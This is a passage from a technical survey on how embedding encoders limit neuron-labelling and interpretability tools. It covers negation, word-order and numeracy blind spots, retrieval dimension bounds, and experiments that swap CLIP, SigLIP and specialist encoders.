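More data shrinks $r$ but not $e$. In the worst case, an encoder that is wrong on 5% of inputs could reduce accuracy by up to 0.10, over four times the sampling term in the example with 50,000 inputs. The effect in practice depends on how the errors are distributed. If they are spread evenly over all the concepts, every label's score drops by a similar amount and the right one may still score highest. Errors concentrated on one concept are more dangerous. Suppose 10% of sentences contain a negation, a feature fires on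 exactly those sentences, and the encoder never detects negation. The label "negation" is perfect, but its measured accuracy is only 0.90, the same as for any other label that the encoder never applies.

The bound also compares the chosen label only with others in the concept set $C$. Yan and colleagues open with a chest X-ray model whose pneumonia diagnosis is attributed to a neuron for lung opacity, when the neuron responds to markings specific to one hospital. Their guarantee does not prevent this mistake. If $C$ contains "lung opacity" but nothing about hospital markings, "lung opacity" may well be the best label available, and the inequality holds. A low similarity score would be a warning, but the score could be quite high if that hospital treats many pneumonia patients.

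Yan and colleagues also offer a way to measure how stable a label is. They resample the probing dataset with replacement, label the feature again each time, and keep the labels that account for most of the results. In their experiments on ResNet-50, with both CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection, they used 100 samples and kept enough labels to cover 95 of the 100 results. A theorem bounds the chance that this set of labels includes the right one.

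The theorem assumes that the right concept is in the concept set and that its true similarity exceeds that of every other concept by some margin. With 20,000 concepts and 50,000 inputs, the formula for accuracy gives a useful result only if that margin exceeds roughly 0.021, and the similarities of near-synonyms will often differ by less. Every resampled dataset also goes through the same encoder, so a consistent encoder error produces a consistent label, and high stability is evidence only against sampling noise.

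### How much one vector can hold

Even an ideally trained encoder might be unable to represent every concept on a long list. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for search engines in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. In a search engine, a query vector should have a higher dot product with the vectors of relevant documents than with those of all other documents. In a labelling tool, the query corresponds to a label and the documents to the probing images or texts.

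Suppose that there are $n$ documents, and that for every possible set of $k$ of them some query ranks exactly those first. Suppose also that the lowest-scoring relevant document beats the best irrelevant one by at least $2\gamma$. Two queries that pick out different sets must then have vectors at least $2\gamma$ apart, and a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only so many unit vectors at that spacing. Weller and colleagues conclude that

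$$d\ \ge\ \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

With a million documents and $\gamma=0.1$, an embedding needs at least 12 dimensions to retrieve every possible pair, 425 to retrieve every set of 100, and 3,296 to retrieve every set of 1,000. The largest encoders in research use about 4,096 dimensions.

These figures apply when every possible set must be retrievable. A tool with a fixed concept set needs to retrieve far fewer: with 20,000 labels, it needs to pick out at most 20,000 sets of images. If each label picks out a different set of the same size, replacing $\binom{n}{k}$ with 20,000 gives a minimum of five dimensions. The theorem is therefore no obstacle to CLIP-Dissect's default word list.

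Later work makes a shortage of dimensions look even less likely as an explanation. Weller and colleagues note that when each query has at most $k$ relevant documents, about $2k$ dimensions are enough for any number of documents if no margin is required, though the construction generally needs infinite precision. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) then showed in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that compact vectors can have good margins too. Under the same limit on relevant documents, they can achieve nearly the best possible margin with a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log n$, which grows only logarithmically with the number of documents, $n$.

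Trained encoders perform far worse than vectors of their size could. To test them, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT from short texts about what people like, with queries such as "who likes apples?". Its small version has 46 documents and 1,000 queries with two correct answers each. Vectors optimised directly for the task need only 12 dimensions to answer every query correctly. The best single-vector encoder, with thousands of dimensions, found fewer than 60% of the correct answers in its top two results.

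Researchers have since disagreed about the cause. Weller and colleagues trained an encoder on similar examples and saw almost no improvement. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) cites later experiments in which training on the task closed much of the gap between single-vector encoders and those that keep several vectors per text. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) also attributes LIMIT's difficulty mainly to causes other than geometry, and reports that on realistic search benchmarks encoders often fall far short of what their document vectors would allow. For interpretability, this suggests that an encoder's blind spot is more likely to come from training than from too few dimensions, so larger vectors may not fix it.

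Agarwal and colleagues proved that for some queries combining "and" with "or", the number of dimensions needed grows exponentially with query length if each text has one vector, but the number of coordinates needed grows only polynomially if each text has several. On their shopping benchmark, which pairs such queries with 50,000 products, encoders with several vectors per text did two to ten times better than single-vector encoders before any training on the task and about twice as well after it. A label such as "a dog or a wolf, in snow or on ice" has the same logical form, but the proof concerns growth as queries get longer, so we can infer little from it about a label with two short clauses. Most current concept sets consist of single words or short phrases, so the result matters more for tools that would search for compound concepts. Among existing text tools, *NeuronScope* comes closest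 to using several vectors per text, because it works with short segments.

LIMIT also provides some support for the reply to the negation example. When Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model, all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries at once, it answered every query correctly. A model that reads the texts can evidently recover distinctions that retrieval with single vectors misses. But Gemini was given every relevant document, whereas PRISM's labelling model reads only a sample that the encoder helped to select.

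Weller and colleagues say they cannot prove in advance which types of combination an encoder will miss, so the theory offers no list of blind spots to check an interpretability tool against. Blind spots may be easier to find by experiment. *With Argus Eyes* reports that simple probes can predict blind spots for particular entities in off-the-shelf search encoders.

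## Tests of embedding models on their own: which distinctions they blur

A researcher can test an encoder for blind spots without a target network by changing one thing about a text, embedding both versions and measuring how far the vector moves. The distance means little by itself, since any edit moves a vector somewhat and some encoders give nearly every pair of texts a high cosine similarity. The researcher therefore has to compare it with the distance produced by a second edit that ought to matter less.

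Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, compare negation with a trivial edit, using what they call Concept Separation Curves. Their program makes up to three copies of each sentence with an extra article ("a" or "the") and up to three with an extra "not", then computes the cosine similarity between each copy and the original. This gives one distribution of similarities for articles and one for "not". After scaling each distribution to a total of one, the program adds up the part that they share:

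$$\text{overlap}=\sum_{s=-1}^{1}\min\bigl(p_{\text{article}}(s),\,p_{\text{not}}(s)\bigr)$$

The overlap ranges from 0, where the two edits never give the same similarity, to 1, where their effects are indistinguishable. The table gives the overlaps on Dutch and English web text. "Short" is a subset whose sentences are about as long as those in a Dutch list of job skills, almost all of which have ten tokens or fewer.

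| Encoder | Dutch, short | Dutch, all | English, short | English, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroNLP (Dutch) | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| LaBSE (multilingual) | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| TF-IDF (weighted word counts) | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| FastText (version for each language) | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| MPNet | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| RobBERTa | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

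GroNLP separates the two edits well in Dutch but poorly in English, where LaBSE does best. Longer sentences increase the overlap for every encoder that separates the edits at all, probably because one word is a smaller share of a longer text. This matters for pipelines like PRISM, which embeds excerpts of up to 512 tokens.

The program inserts "not" at random places, so some copies are ungrammatical or do not reverse the meaning. A low overlap also doesn't prove that an encoder represents negation. TF-IDF only counts words, yet it scores 0.30 on the list of job skills, far better than MPNet's 0.98. It may give "not" more weight than "the" because "not" is rarer. Nor does the overlap show which set of similarities is higher. On the job skills, FastText gives sentences with an added "not" higher similarities to the original than sentences with an added article.

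MPNet's result is odd in another way because many of its similarities are close to -1, as if one extra word had reversed the vector's direction. Keuren and colleagues compare this to a hashing algorithm that depends on word positions, but a fault in the set-up could also explain it.

### Negation in newer encoders

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested newer encoders, including the one in PRISM, on grammatical negations. The main experiment used sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, and Cao checked whether an encoder placed the original closer to its partner or to its negation.

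For pairs that people rated as near-paraphrases, eight general-purpose encoders placed the original sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation in 77% of cases on average. One encoder, gte-base-en-v1.5, gave "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a cosine similarity of 0.94 with its negation and 0.82 with a paraphrase. An encoder based on MPNet placed the paraphrase closer in 71% of cases, which is another reason to doubt the hashing explanation.

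A harder benchmark, SemAntoNeg, tests whether an encoder can pick the correct paraphrase among three candidates that combine negations with antonyms. Guessing gives 33%. The eight encoders averaged 59%, while two older sentence encoders were at chance. Cao also tried three encoders built on large language models. The best, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, reached 82%, but the smaller gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct, which PRISM uses, reached only 55%.

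These tests assume that negation should affect similarity more than a change of wording does, but whether it should depends on what the embeddings are used for. Someone searching for studies of a drug wants both those that found an effect and those that did not. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) sets target similarities of -1 for a statement and its negation, 0 for a statement and a version that begins "there is no evidence that", and 1 for a statement and a hedged version. An encoder that misses these targets may still work well for search, but it would be poorly suited to testing whether a feature responds to negation.

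### Present in the vector, faint in the cosine

An encoder can fail such tests even if its vectors contain the information. Cao investigated this by reweighting the coordinates, without retraining the encoder. For a text $T$, its paraphrase $P$ and its negation $N$, coordinate $k$ contributes

$$v_k=\frac{T_kP_k}{\|T\|\,\|P\|}-\frac{T_kN_k}{\|T\|\,\|N\|}$$

to the gap between the two cosines. If $v_k$ is large, the coordinate helps to place the paraphrase closer than the negation. Cao averaged $v_k$ over training examples, rescaled the averages so that the largest was 1, and multiplied each coordinate by a weight that grows exponentially with its average:

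$$w_k=\frac{e^{a\bar v_k}}{\sum_j e^{a\bar v_j}}$$

The constant $a$ controls how strongly the weights favour negation.

With 200 training examples from SemAntoNeg, the average score of the eight encoders rose from 59% to 74%, and gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct rose from 55% to 72%. This suggests that the vectors already contained much of the information about negation. Plain cosine similarity and k-means give every coordinate equal weight, so the few that carry negation have little effect on the result.

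If an encoder has a blind spot in the strict sense, later steps cannot recover the missing distinction. Negation in these encoders is a weaker case, because a pipeline could recover some of it with different weights. But the analyst would have to know that negation matters before choosing those weights, and a tool for discovering concepts is supposed to work without that knowledge.

Sentence vectors can preserve fine details. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on the sentence vectors of e5-large-v2, a common search encoder. Among the SAE's 12,288 features, they found one for the number 21, one for sentences that begin "There is" and one for phrases that introduce quotations. These are selected examples from one encoder, so they don't show how often such details survive or how much they affect cosine similarity.

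### Word order and who did what to whom

Cosine similarity can also fail to reflect who does what to whom in a sentence. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) started from 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" and paired them with variants. One variant kept the meaning and changed the syntax ("the author was saved by the lawyer"), while another kept the syntax and reversed the roles ("the author saved the lawyer"). People also rated how similar the sentences in each pair were.

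In four language models (BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon), the cosines followed syntax and barely reflected whether the roles matched, unlike the human ratings. Some attention heads, the components that pass information between words, did track the roles. All four models were trained to predict words, not to give similar sentences similar vectors, so the result is weak evidence about encoders like gte-Qwen2.

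In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) tested trained encoders, including EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Every sentence followed the template "the [subject] will [verb] the [object]", with occupations such as "chef" as subjects and objects. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the encoders' vectors, identified the subject, verb and object with high accuracy. But the subject always came first, so a probe could succeed by using word position alone. The experiment therefore does not show that the encoders would match an active sentence with its passive version.

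Their account of the vectors helps to explain how roles can be easy to read out and still have little effect on similarity. They model a sentence vector as a sum of word-role pairings,

$$h=\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i$$

where $f_i$ represents a word, $r_i$ represents its role, and $\otimes$ multiplies every coordinate of one by every coordinate of the other. Followed by a linear map, this model accounted for over 90% of the variation in the encoders' vectors.

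To see what it implies for cosines, leave out the linear map and suppose that all the word vectors are perpendicular, that all vectors have length one, and that the verb's role is perpendicular to the other two. Let $\rho$ be the cosine between the subject role and the object role. The vectors for "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" then have a cosine of

$$\frac{1+2\rho}{3}$$

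If $\rho$ is 0.9, this cosine is 0.93. Replacing "chef" with "linguist" and keeping the roles the same gives a cosine of only 0.67. A clustering method would therefore separate chefs from linguists long before it separated the two versions of who saw whom, even though a linear probe could tell those versions apart perfectly. The real values depend on the linear map, and Zhang and McCoy did not measure the cosines of role-reversed pairs.

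In 2023, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that CLIP and similar image-text encoders often represent a caption much like a bag of words, with little information about word order. Such a model may score "the grass is eating the horse" about as high as "the horse is eating the grass" for the same picture. In contrastive training, the wrong captions usually describe different pictures, so the model can find the right caption from its words alone. Adding reordered captions to the training data as wrong answers improved the scores, which suggests that the problem came more from training than from the vector format. Later encoders differ in their data and training, so each needs to be tested separately.

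CLIP-Dissect's default concept set consists of single words, so word order within a label cannot matter. It would matter for a feature that responds to a relation, such as a dog chasing a person. Adding "a dog chasing a person" to the concept set would make that label available, but an encoder that ignores word order would give "a person chasing a dog" nearly the same score.

A larger model does not always solve the problem. *Set-Theoretic Compositionality of Sentence Embeddings* (Bansal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) tests 16 encoders on about 192,000 synthetic examples of overlap, difference and union between sentences. For each overlap example, GPT-3.5 merged a news sentence with the sentence before it and, separately, with the sentence after it. The shared sentence should be at least as similar to each merged sentence as the merged sentences are to each other. A similar property matters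 for labelling, because a good label states what a feature's examples share.

SBERT, an older family of small encoders, met the criteria more consistently than the nine models based on large language models. Several of those nine, including Llama and Mistral, are ordinary language models that were not trained to compare texts, which may explain much of the difference.

### Numbers

Numbers are among the clearest weaknesses of text encoders. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the question's vector should be closer to the vector for "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" than to the vector for the same sentence with 5%. The correct answer was closer 54% of the time, averaged across 13 encoders and 18 number formats, while guessing would give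 50%.

Embedding models built on large language models averaged 56%, against 51% for smaller ones. NV-Embed-v2 had the best single result, 74% on numbers such as 0.8. The average for four-digit integers was exactly at chance. Further training on financial text did not clearly help.

This task is harder than telling two numbers apart, because the encoder must also place the question closer to the number that satisfies it. An encoder could give the 5% and 20% sentences quite different vectors and still fail. The encoders did markedly better on questions about values above a threshold than on questions about values below one. A tendency to place larger numbers closer to both kinds of question would produce this pattern. The low scores are therefore good evidence against using these encoders to match a feature to a label like "percentages above 15", but weaker evidence that they blur the numbers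 themselves.

In a separate experiment, Deng and colleagues put every integer from 1 to 1,000 into the same sentence about a shareholder and used Qwen3-Embedding-8B to compare the sentences for neighbouring numbers. The cosine similarities were close to 1, well above those between the same numbers without a sentence. Shortening the financial questions to the form "Which number is above 200?" also improved most encoders' scores. Like the sentence-length effect for negation, these results suggest that a detail affects an embedding less as the surrounding text gets longer. This favours tools that embed short segments, such as *NeuronScope*.

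### Tone, style and reasoning

Features can also respond to how a text is written. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary "dense" embeddings, whose coordinates have no individual meaning, with vectors made from SAE features. They ran each text through the large language model Llama 3.3 70B and recorded each SAE feature's strongest activation anywhere in the text. Each coordinate therefore corresponds to a labelled feature, such as "mentions of dogs". A user can keep only the coordinates relevant to tone, for example, and cluster the texts by those.

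One test used 960 artificial news paragraphs that varied independently in topic, sentiment, writing style and whether they focused on the past, present or future. The SAE vectors could group the paragraphs by each of these properties, while the dense vectors kept grouping them by topic.

Another test used 1,000 written solutions to school mathematics problems. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, a dense encoder, grouped them by the subject of the problem, such as money or travel times. SAE vectors restricted to reasoning-related features grouped them by how the solver explained the steps, for example with "first" and "then" or with "so" and "since".

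Jiang and colleagues also measured how tightly these groups clustered in the dense encoder's space. The dense clusters they display were between 16 and 46 standard deviations tighter than random groups of texts, and the reasoning-style clusters only about 2 to 4. The dense vectors therefore captured reasoning style, but too weakly for it to determine the clusters. When a language model sorted the solutions using only the cluster descriptions, it correctly assigned 55% to 75% of the solutions in each displayed SAE cluster, compared with 42% to 98% for the dense clusters, so the SAE clusters were not always more distinct.

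The retrieval test used 30 to 50 queries about properties of texts for each of six collections of 10,000 texts, and a language model judged which texts matched. One query asked for responses stuck in a repetitive loop. The dense encoder returned texts on the topics of repetition and lost context, while the SAE method returned texts that repeated themselves.

The strongest dense baseline first had a language model write example phrases for each query, then searched for texts similar to them. Measured by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards ranking relevant texts high, the SAE method beat it on:

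- chatbot responses, 0.418 to 0.373
- reasoning traces, 0.409 to 0.333
- short stories, 0.468 to 0.406

The SAE method scored lower on chatbot prompts (0.361 against 0.412) and about the same on biology abstracts and general web text. Merging the two rankings beat both methods on every collection except reasoning traces, so each method found relevant texts that the other missed. Results also varied widely between queries. The SAE method scored 0.81 against 0.24 for prompts that mix languages, but 0.44 against 0.86 for requests for jokes.

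The SAE vectors in this comparison come from a 70-billion-parameter language model and an SAE trained on chatbot conversations, so their advantage may not be due entirely to sparse, labelled coordinates. The method also still needs a dense encoder to find the features whose labels match a query, and any errors in that step carry over into its results. On two sets of tweets that people had labelled for sentiment and emotion, none of the methods recovered the human categories. An SAE with many features for kinds of sadness and few for surprise, for instance, may split sadness into several groups before it separates sadness from surprise.

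### Can the encoder be told what to look for?

One possible response to these results is to give the encoder instructions, which many newer encoders accept. The user adds a sentence about the task to the text, and the encoder produces a vector meant for that task. If the default vectors emphasise topic, the user could ask for tone or negation instead.

Jiang and colleagues tested Instructor-Large, an encoder trained to follow instructions about what to represent. They instructed it to represent the mathematics solutions for clustering by "step by step reasoning style", but it still grouped them by content (durations, money and counting objects). For film summaries, an instruction to focus on how the characters are described produced groups close to genres, such as war, crime and romance. It also grouped the artificial news paragraphs by topic, whichever property the instruction named.

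Other encoders may do better than Instructor-Large. Cao's tests included four encoders that take instructions, which scored between 55% and 82% on SemAntoNeg. Cao concluded that such models differ in how well they follow instructions and apply them to new tasks. Even the best of the four gained about six points from reweighting, so its vectors contained information about negation that the instruction had not brought out.

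Instructions also require the analyst to know which property to name. This makes them more useful for checking a hypothesis, for example that a feature responds to sarcasm, than for finding out what an unfamiliar feature responds to. For an unfamiliar feature, the analyst could cluster the same activating examples several times, with instructions for topic, grammar, tone and so on, and compare the groupings. This would help only if the encoder followed the instructions, which Instructor-Large did not.

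### From a blurred distinction to a missed concept

If an encoder blurs a distinction in these tests, any pipeline built on that encoder may miss it too. The negation example in the theory section assumed an encoder that gives topic far more weight than negation, and Cao's results make that assumption plausible for several real encoders. PRISM may miss the distinction tested by the paraphrase task, since its encoder chose the right paraphrase only 55% of the time on single sentences. The evidence on sentence length and context suggests that longer excerpts would make the task harder.

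None of these experiments shows that PRISM has missed a negation feature. GPT-2 XL may have no neuron that responds to negation across topics. If it has one, Gemini might still name the negation despite a poor grouping. The tests also mostly compare near-identical sentences, whereas a feature's activating examples usually differ in many ways at once. To find out whether the blurring makes a pipeline miss a real concept, researchers have to run the whole pipeline on a target network, ideally one with a feature already known to respond to that concept.

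## Experiments that swap the embedding model and keep the target network

Running a pipeline twice on the same target network with different encoders shows how much the result depends on the encoder, provided nothing else changes. The probing dataset, concept set and prompts are easy to keep the same. Most tools also select the activating examples before using the encoder, so both runs can share them.

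Clustering takes more care because common versions of k-means choose their starting centres partly by distance, so the same random seed can lead to different starting points in two vector spaces. A researcher can instead start both runs from the same examples and repeat the comparison with many different sets.

Numerical cut-offs cause a similar problem. When Dreyer and colleagues count the concepts in a network with SemanticLens, they leave a neuron unlabelled if its best label scores less than 0.025 above the empty prompt. An encoder whose cosine similarities fall in a narrower range would leave more neurons unlabelled at that cut-off, even if it ranked every label in the same order. A careful experimenter would therefore report results both with the cut-off fixed and with it adjusted for each encoder.

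The simplest result to report is label agreement. For $K$ features labelled with encoders $A$ and $B$, this is the share that receive the same label:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{label}_A(k)=\text{label}_B(k)\bigr]$$

A swap should also report how far the two runs find the same concepts anywhere in the network. If $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the sets of labels that each run assigns at least once, a natural measure is

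$$\frac{|C_A\cap C_B|}{|C_A\cup C_B|}$$

Label agreement and concept overlap can differ widely. Suppose that both encoders label 99 of 100 neurons "dog", but the first labels the last neuron "watermark" and the second labels it "dog". Label agreement is 99%, but concept overlap is only one half, because just one of the two concepts appears with both encoders. An auditor who used the second encoder would not learn about the watermarks.

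For tools that group examples, the usual measure is the adjusted Rand index. It is the share of example pairs that two groupings both put together or both keep apart, corrected for chance. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated groupings score about 0.

These figures need a baseline, because labels also change for other reasons. When Yan and colleagues reran CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50 with resampled probing images, a neuron's most frequent label came up in 67% of runs on average. An encoder swap that changed a third of the labels would therefore disturb the results about as much as resampling the probing images.

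No published experiment seems to report label agreement, cluster agreement and concept overlap together. For image networks, researchers have swapped encoders and compared the quality of the resulting labels, but even this comparison seems to be missing for text.

### Three CLIP models in two labelling tools

Dreyer and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect and SemanticLens with three encoders: OpenAI's original CLIP, a CLIP model trained on the public LAION collection of captioned images, and Mobile-CLIP. They labelled neurons in the last feature layer of five image classifiers, choosing labels from three concept sets. One set contained the 1,000 ImageNet class names, and the other two included object parts, colours and textures.

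To score a label, they used an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to make 40 pictures of it and measured the neuron's average response. Let $R(c)$ be that average for label $c$, and let $R_{\text{low}}$ and $R_{\text{high}}$ be the lowest and highest averages that any label in the concept set produces. The score of label $c$ is

$$\frac{R(c)-R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}}-R_{\text{low}}}$$

A label scores 1 if its pictures activate the neuron more than any other label's pictures do, and 0 if they activate it least. Random labels average about 0.16 over the same networks and concept sets.

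The table gives the mean scores when every label was written as "a photograph of a ...". The tools selected the activating images by either the neuron's mean response over the image or its peak response.

| Tool and selection of images | OpenAI CLIP | LAION CLIP | Mobile-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect, mean response | 0.586 | 0.580 | 0.576 |
| CLIP-Dissect, peak response | 0.588 | 0.582 | 0.581 |
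| SemanticLens, mean response | 0.518 | 0.491 | 0.542 |
| SemanticLens, peak response | 0.523 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

With CLIP-Dissect, the encoders' scores differed by at most 0.01. With SemanticLens, the gap between the best and worst encoders was 0.05 to 0.08, depending on the other settings. Changing the prompt from "dog" to "a photograph of a dog" had almost as large an effect, raising SemanticLens's scores by 0.04 to 0.06.

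The contrast between the tools probably comes from how they turn similarities into labels. Suppose an encoder places one label fairly close to every picture. CLIP-Dissect's score penalizes labels that fit every picture, which should cancel much of this preference. SemanticLens subtracts only the similarity to an empty prompt, which is the same for every label, so the favoured label keeps its advantage. If this explanation is right, changing how a tool scores labels can make it less dependent on its encoder, even without a better encoder.

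OpenAI's CLIP and the LAION model have the same architecture, so the difference between them, 0.03 to 0.04 with SemanticLens, must come from how they were trained. The standard errors are also around 0.03, so the exact order of the encoders is uncertain. But because all three encoders labelled the same networks, a neuron-by-neuron comparison could detect smaller differences than these separate averages can. Dreyer and colleagues write that the LAION model did worst with both tools, but with CLIP-Dissect it slightly outscored Mobile-CLIP whenever the prompt was used.

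The ranking of encoders can also depend on how many activating images the tool uses. On ResNet classifiers, CLIP-Dissect with OpenAI's CLIP kept improving up to 50 images, the largest number tested. With the other two encoders, it did best at about 15 images and then declined, eventually scoring lower than it had with five. Comparing encoders at 15 images could therefore favour a different one than comparing them at 50, so testing a single setting is not enough.

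The main gap in this experiment is that it compares scores and not labels. If a neuron responds equally strongly to pictures of dogs and pictures of leashes, "dog" and "leash" receive the same score, so two encoders could label that neuron differently without changing the averages. The near-identical scores for CLIP-Dissect show that the three encoders gave labels of similar quality, but the labels themselves might still differ for many neurons.

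The generated pictures also depend on an encoder, because Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version used in this test, processes its prompts with a text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP. If CLIP misrepresents a label's meaning, pictures generated from that label may be wrong in the same way.

### Comparing the encoders with people

Dreyer and colleagues also tested whether the encoders' similarities match human judgement. They report over 218 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After filtering, they kept 218 results: 59 on the similarity of neurons, 74 on clarity and 85 on polysemanticity. Their comparison of encoders uses only the 59 similarity results.

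Each question in the similarity study showed three groups of ten image crops. Two of the groups came from the 20 crops that most activated one neuron, dealt alternately into two piles. The third came from another neuron, and both neurons were random choices. Participants picked the odd group out, then rated their confidence and how similar the odd group was to the others. The encoder's version of that last rating is the average cosine between the vector of the odd group and the vectors of the matching groups $a$ and $b$:

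$$s=\tfrac12\bigl(\cos(\vartheta_{\text{odd}},\vartheta_a)+\cos(\vartheta_{\text{odd}},\vartheta_b)\bigr)$$

Overall, the computed measures had correlations above 0.74 with the human answers. For similarity, the correlation varied across the four encoders compared, which were the three CLIP models and DINOv2. DINOv2 was trained on images without text, and *PURE* also uses it alongside CLIP. Among the CLIP models, the newer and more capable ones matched the human answers better.

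A correlation of 0.74 with people leaves a lot of room for two encoders to disagree with each other. If their similarities have correlations $r_A$ and $r_B$ with the same human ratings, their correlation with each other must satisfy

$$r_{AB}\ \ge\ r_Ar_B-\sqrt{(1-r_A^2)(1-r_B^2)}$$

If two encoders' scores each correlate at 0.74 with human ratings, the correlation between the encoders could be as low as about 0.10. Real encoders surely agree more than that because they share much of their training, but their correlations with human ratings don't determine how much more. Correlating the encoders' scores with each other would measure this directly and require no new participants.

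People found the odd group in 85.6% of cases, while pairing the two groups with the most similar vectors gave the right answer in over 97%. The right answer does not depend on opinion, because two groups belong together if they activated the same neuron. The 97% is therefore evidence that an encoder's vectors can separate one neuron's examples from another's.

But the questions were probably easy, because two random neurons usually respond to quite different things. Four of the six sets of 50 questions came from ResNet50v2, where SemanticLens labelled 146 of the 2,048 neurons in the last layer "dog". At that rate, only about one of these 200 questions would compare two dog neurons. The experiment shows that encoders can tell a dog neuron from a car neuron, but it hardly tests whether they can tell apart neurons for two kinds of fur.

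The human figure is also uncertain. Dreyer and colleagues note that Mechanical Turk workers often hurry, and had already removed participants who scored below 55% (guessing gives 33%) and those whose confidence did not fall as expected when the groups looked more alike. These filters cut 108 sets of answers to 59. The second filter may also raise the correlation with the encoders, because it keeps only people whose ratings follow the expected pattern.

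Replacing cosine similarity with Euclidean distance made little difference to the correlation. This is unsurprising, because for vectors of length one the two measures always rank pairs in the same order:

$$\|u-v\|^2=2-2\cos(u,v)$$

Comparing the mean vectors of two groups matched people's judgments better than comparing individual crops. Averaging reduces the effect of stray background, and it fits the task because people judged each group as a whole.

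In the polysemanticity study, participants saw 20 crops for one neuron and said whether they could find one common theme, two, three or more, or none. SemanticLens's polysemanticity score, which compares two clusters of crops, matched their answers better than either the clarity score or the gain in clarity after clustering. Dreyer and colleagues compute these interpretability scores with DINOv2 by default but take most of their labels from Mobile-CLIP, so a neuron's label and its polysemanticity score can depend on different encoders.

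An encoder's agreement with people is useful for predicting how easily a person will understand a neuron. It is weaker evidence that the encoder suits a particular target network. The participants saw only image crops, and a network may separate those images by a texture that people would not notice and the encoder would not capture.

### A specialist encoder for skin lesions

Dreyer and colleagues switched to WhyLesionCLIP, a CLIP model trained on images of skin lesions, to study a classifier that separates melanoma, a skin cancer, from other skin conditions. They embedded the classifier's neurons with WhyLesionCLIP and compared them with phrases that dermatologists use, such as "blue-white veil" and "irregular streaks".

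SemanticLens found neurons for several of these signs. It also found neurons for a measurement scale, a blue band-aid and red skin, none of which should affect a diagnosis. Tests on altered images confirmed that the artefacts affected the classifier. Adding a reddish tint to pictures of other conditions caused it to make many more mistakes.

They then removed the 40 neurons, out of 512 in the layer, that SemanticLens had linked to such artefacts. The classifier remained very sensitive to the artefacts, and the red tint still lowered its accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20%. The encoder may have missed other neurons that respond to red skin, or the network may spread information about red skin over many neurons whose examples look like something else.

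The study by Dreyer and colleagues is a good example of choosing an encoder to suit the images, but it does not measure how much the choice matters, because they do not report repeating the search with an ordinary CLIP model. If that model found the same artefact neurons but missed the "blue-white veil", the comparison would show what the specialist training adds.

### Replacing the encoder with human labels

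A more drastic swap removes the encoder and uses human labels to decide which concepts are present in each image. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, built two versions of one tool that differ mainly in this way. The tool describes a neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts. If $P(c\mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c$ is present in image $x$, the predicted activation is

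$$s(x)=\sum_i w_i\,P(c_i\mid x)$$

One version takes $P$ from the labels that come with the dataset. The other uses SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, and converts the product of the text vector $E_T(c)$ and the image vector $E_I(x)$ into a probability:

$$P(c\mid x)=\sigma\bigl(a\,E_T(c)\cdot E_I(x)+ab\bigr)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Oikarinen and Weng choose the constants $a$ and $b$ so that the probabilities fit human labels on ImageNet. This calibration also helps when swapping encoders, because it puts cosines from encoders with different ranges on a common scale.

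Each explanation's score is the correlation between its predicted activations and the neuron's real ones on images held back for testing. SigLIP scored higher than human labels on all five target networks. On ResNet-50, it averaged 0.377, compared with 0.292 for human labels.

Much of that gap comes from the available labels rather than from who judged the images. The human version could use only the dataset's class names and broader categories such as "mammal", whereas the SigLIP version also had common nouns and the Broden concepts, 8,438 labels in all. Another test in the paper roughly separates the two effects. When Oikarinen and Weng restricted SigLIP to the 1,000 ImageNet class names, its score fell to 0.338. The larger vocabulary therefore accounts for about 0.04 of the 0.085 gap. About 0.045 remains, even though the human version had slightly more labels to choose from than the restricted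 SigLIP version.

The remaining gap does not mean that SigLIP labels images more accurately than people do. An ImageNet photograph has one class label, so a picture labelled "ox" has no label for the palm tree in the background, but SigLIP can assign a high probability to both. The scoring step also used a model from the SigLIP family, and about half of SigLIP's advantage disappeared when a CLIP model did the scoring.

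In the same paper, replacing SigLIP with OpenAI's CLIP in the explanation step lowered the ResNet-50 score from 0.377 to 0.324, a larger drop than cutting the vocabulary to 1,000 names caused. CLIP's explanations still scored higher than human labels. The test somewhat favours SigLIP because a related model computed the scores. The tool also drops concepts that the encoder rarely detects in the probing images, so the swap may have changed the list of concepts too.

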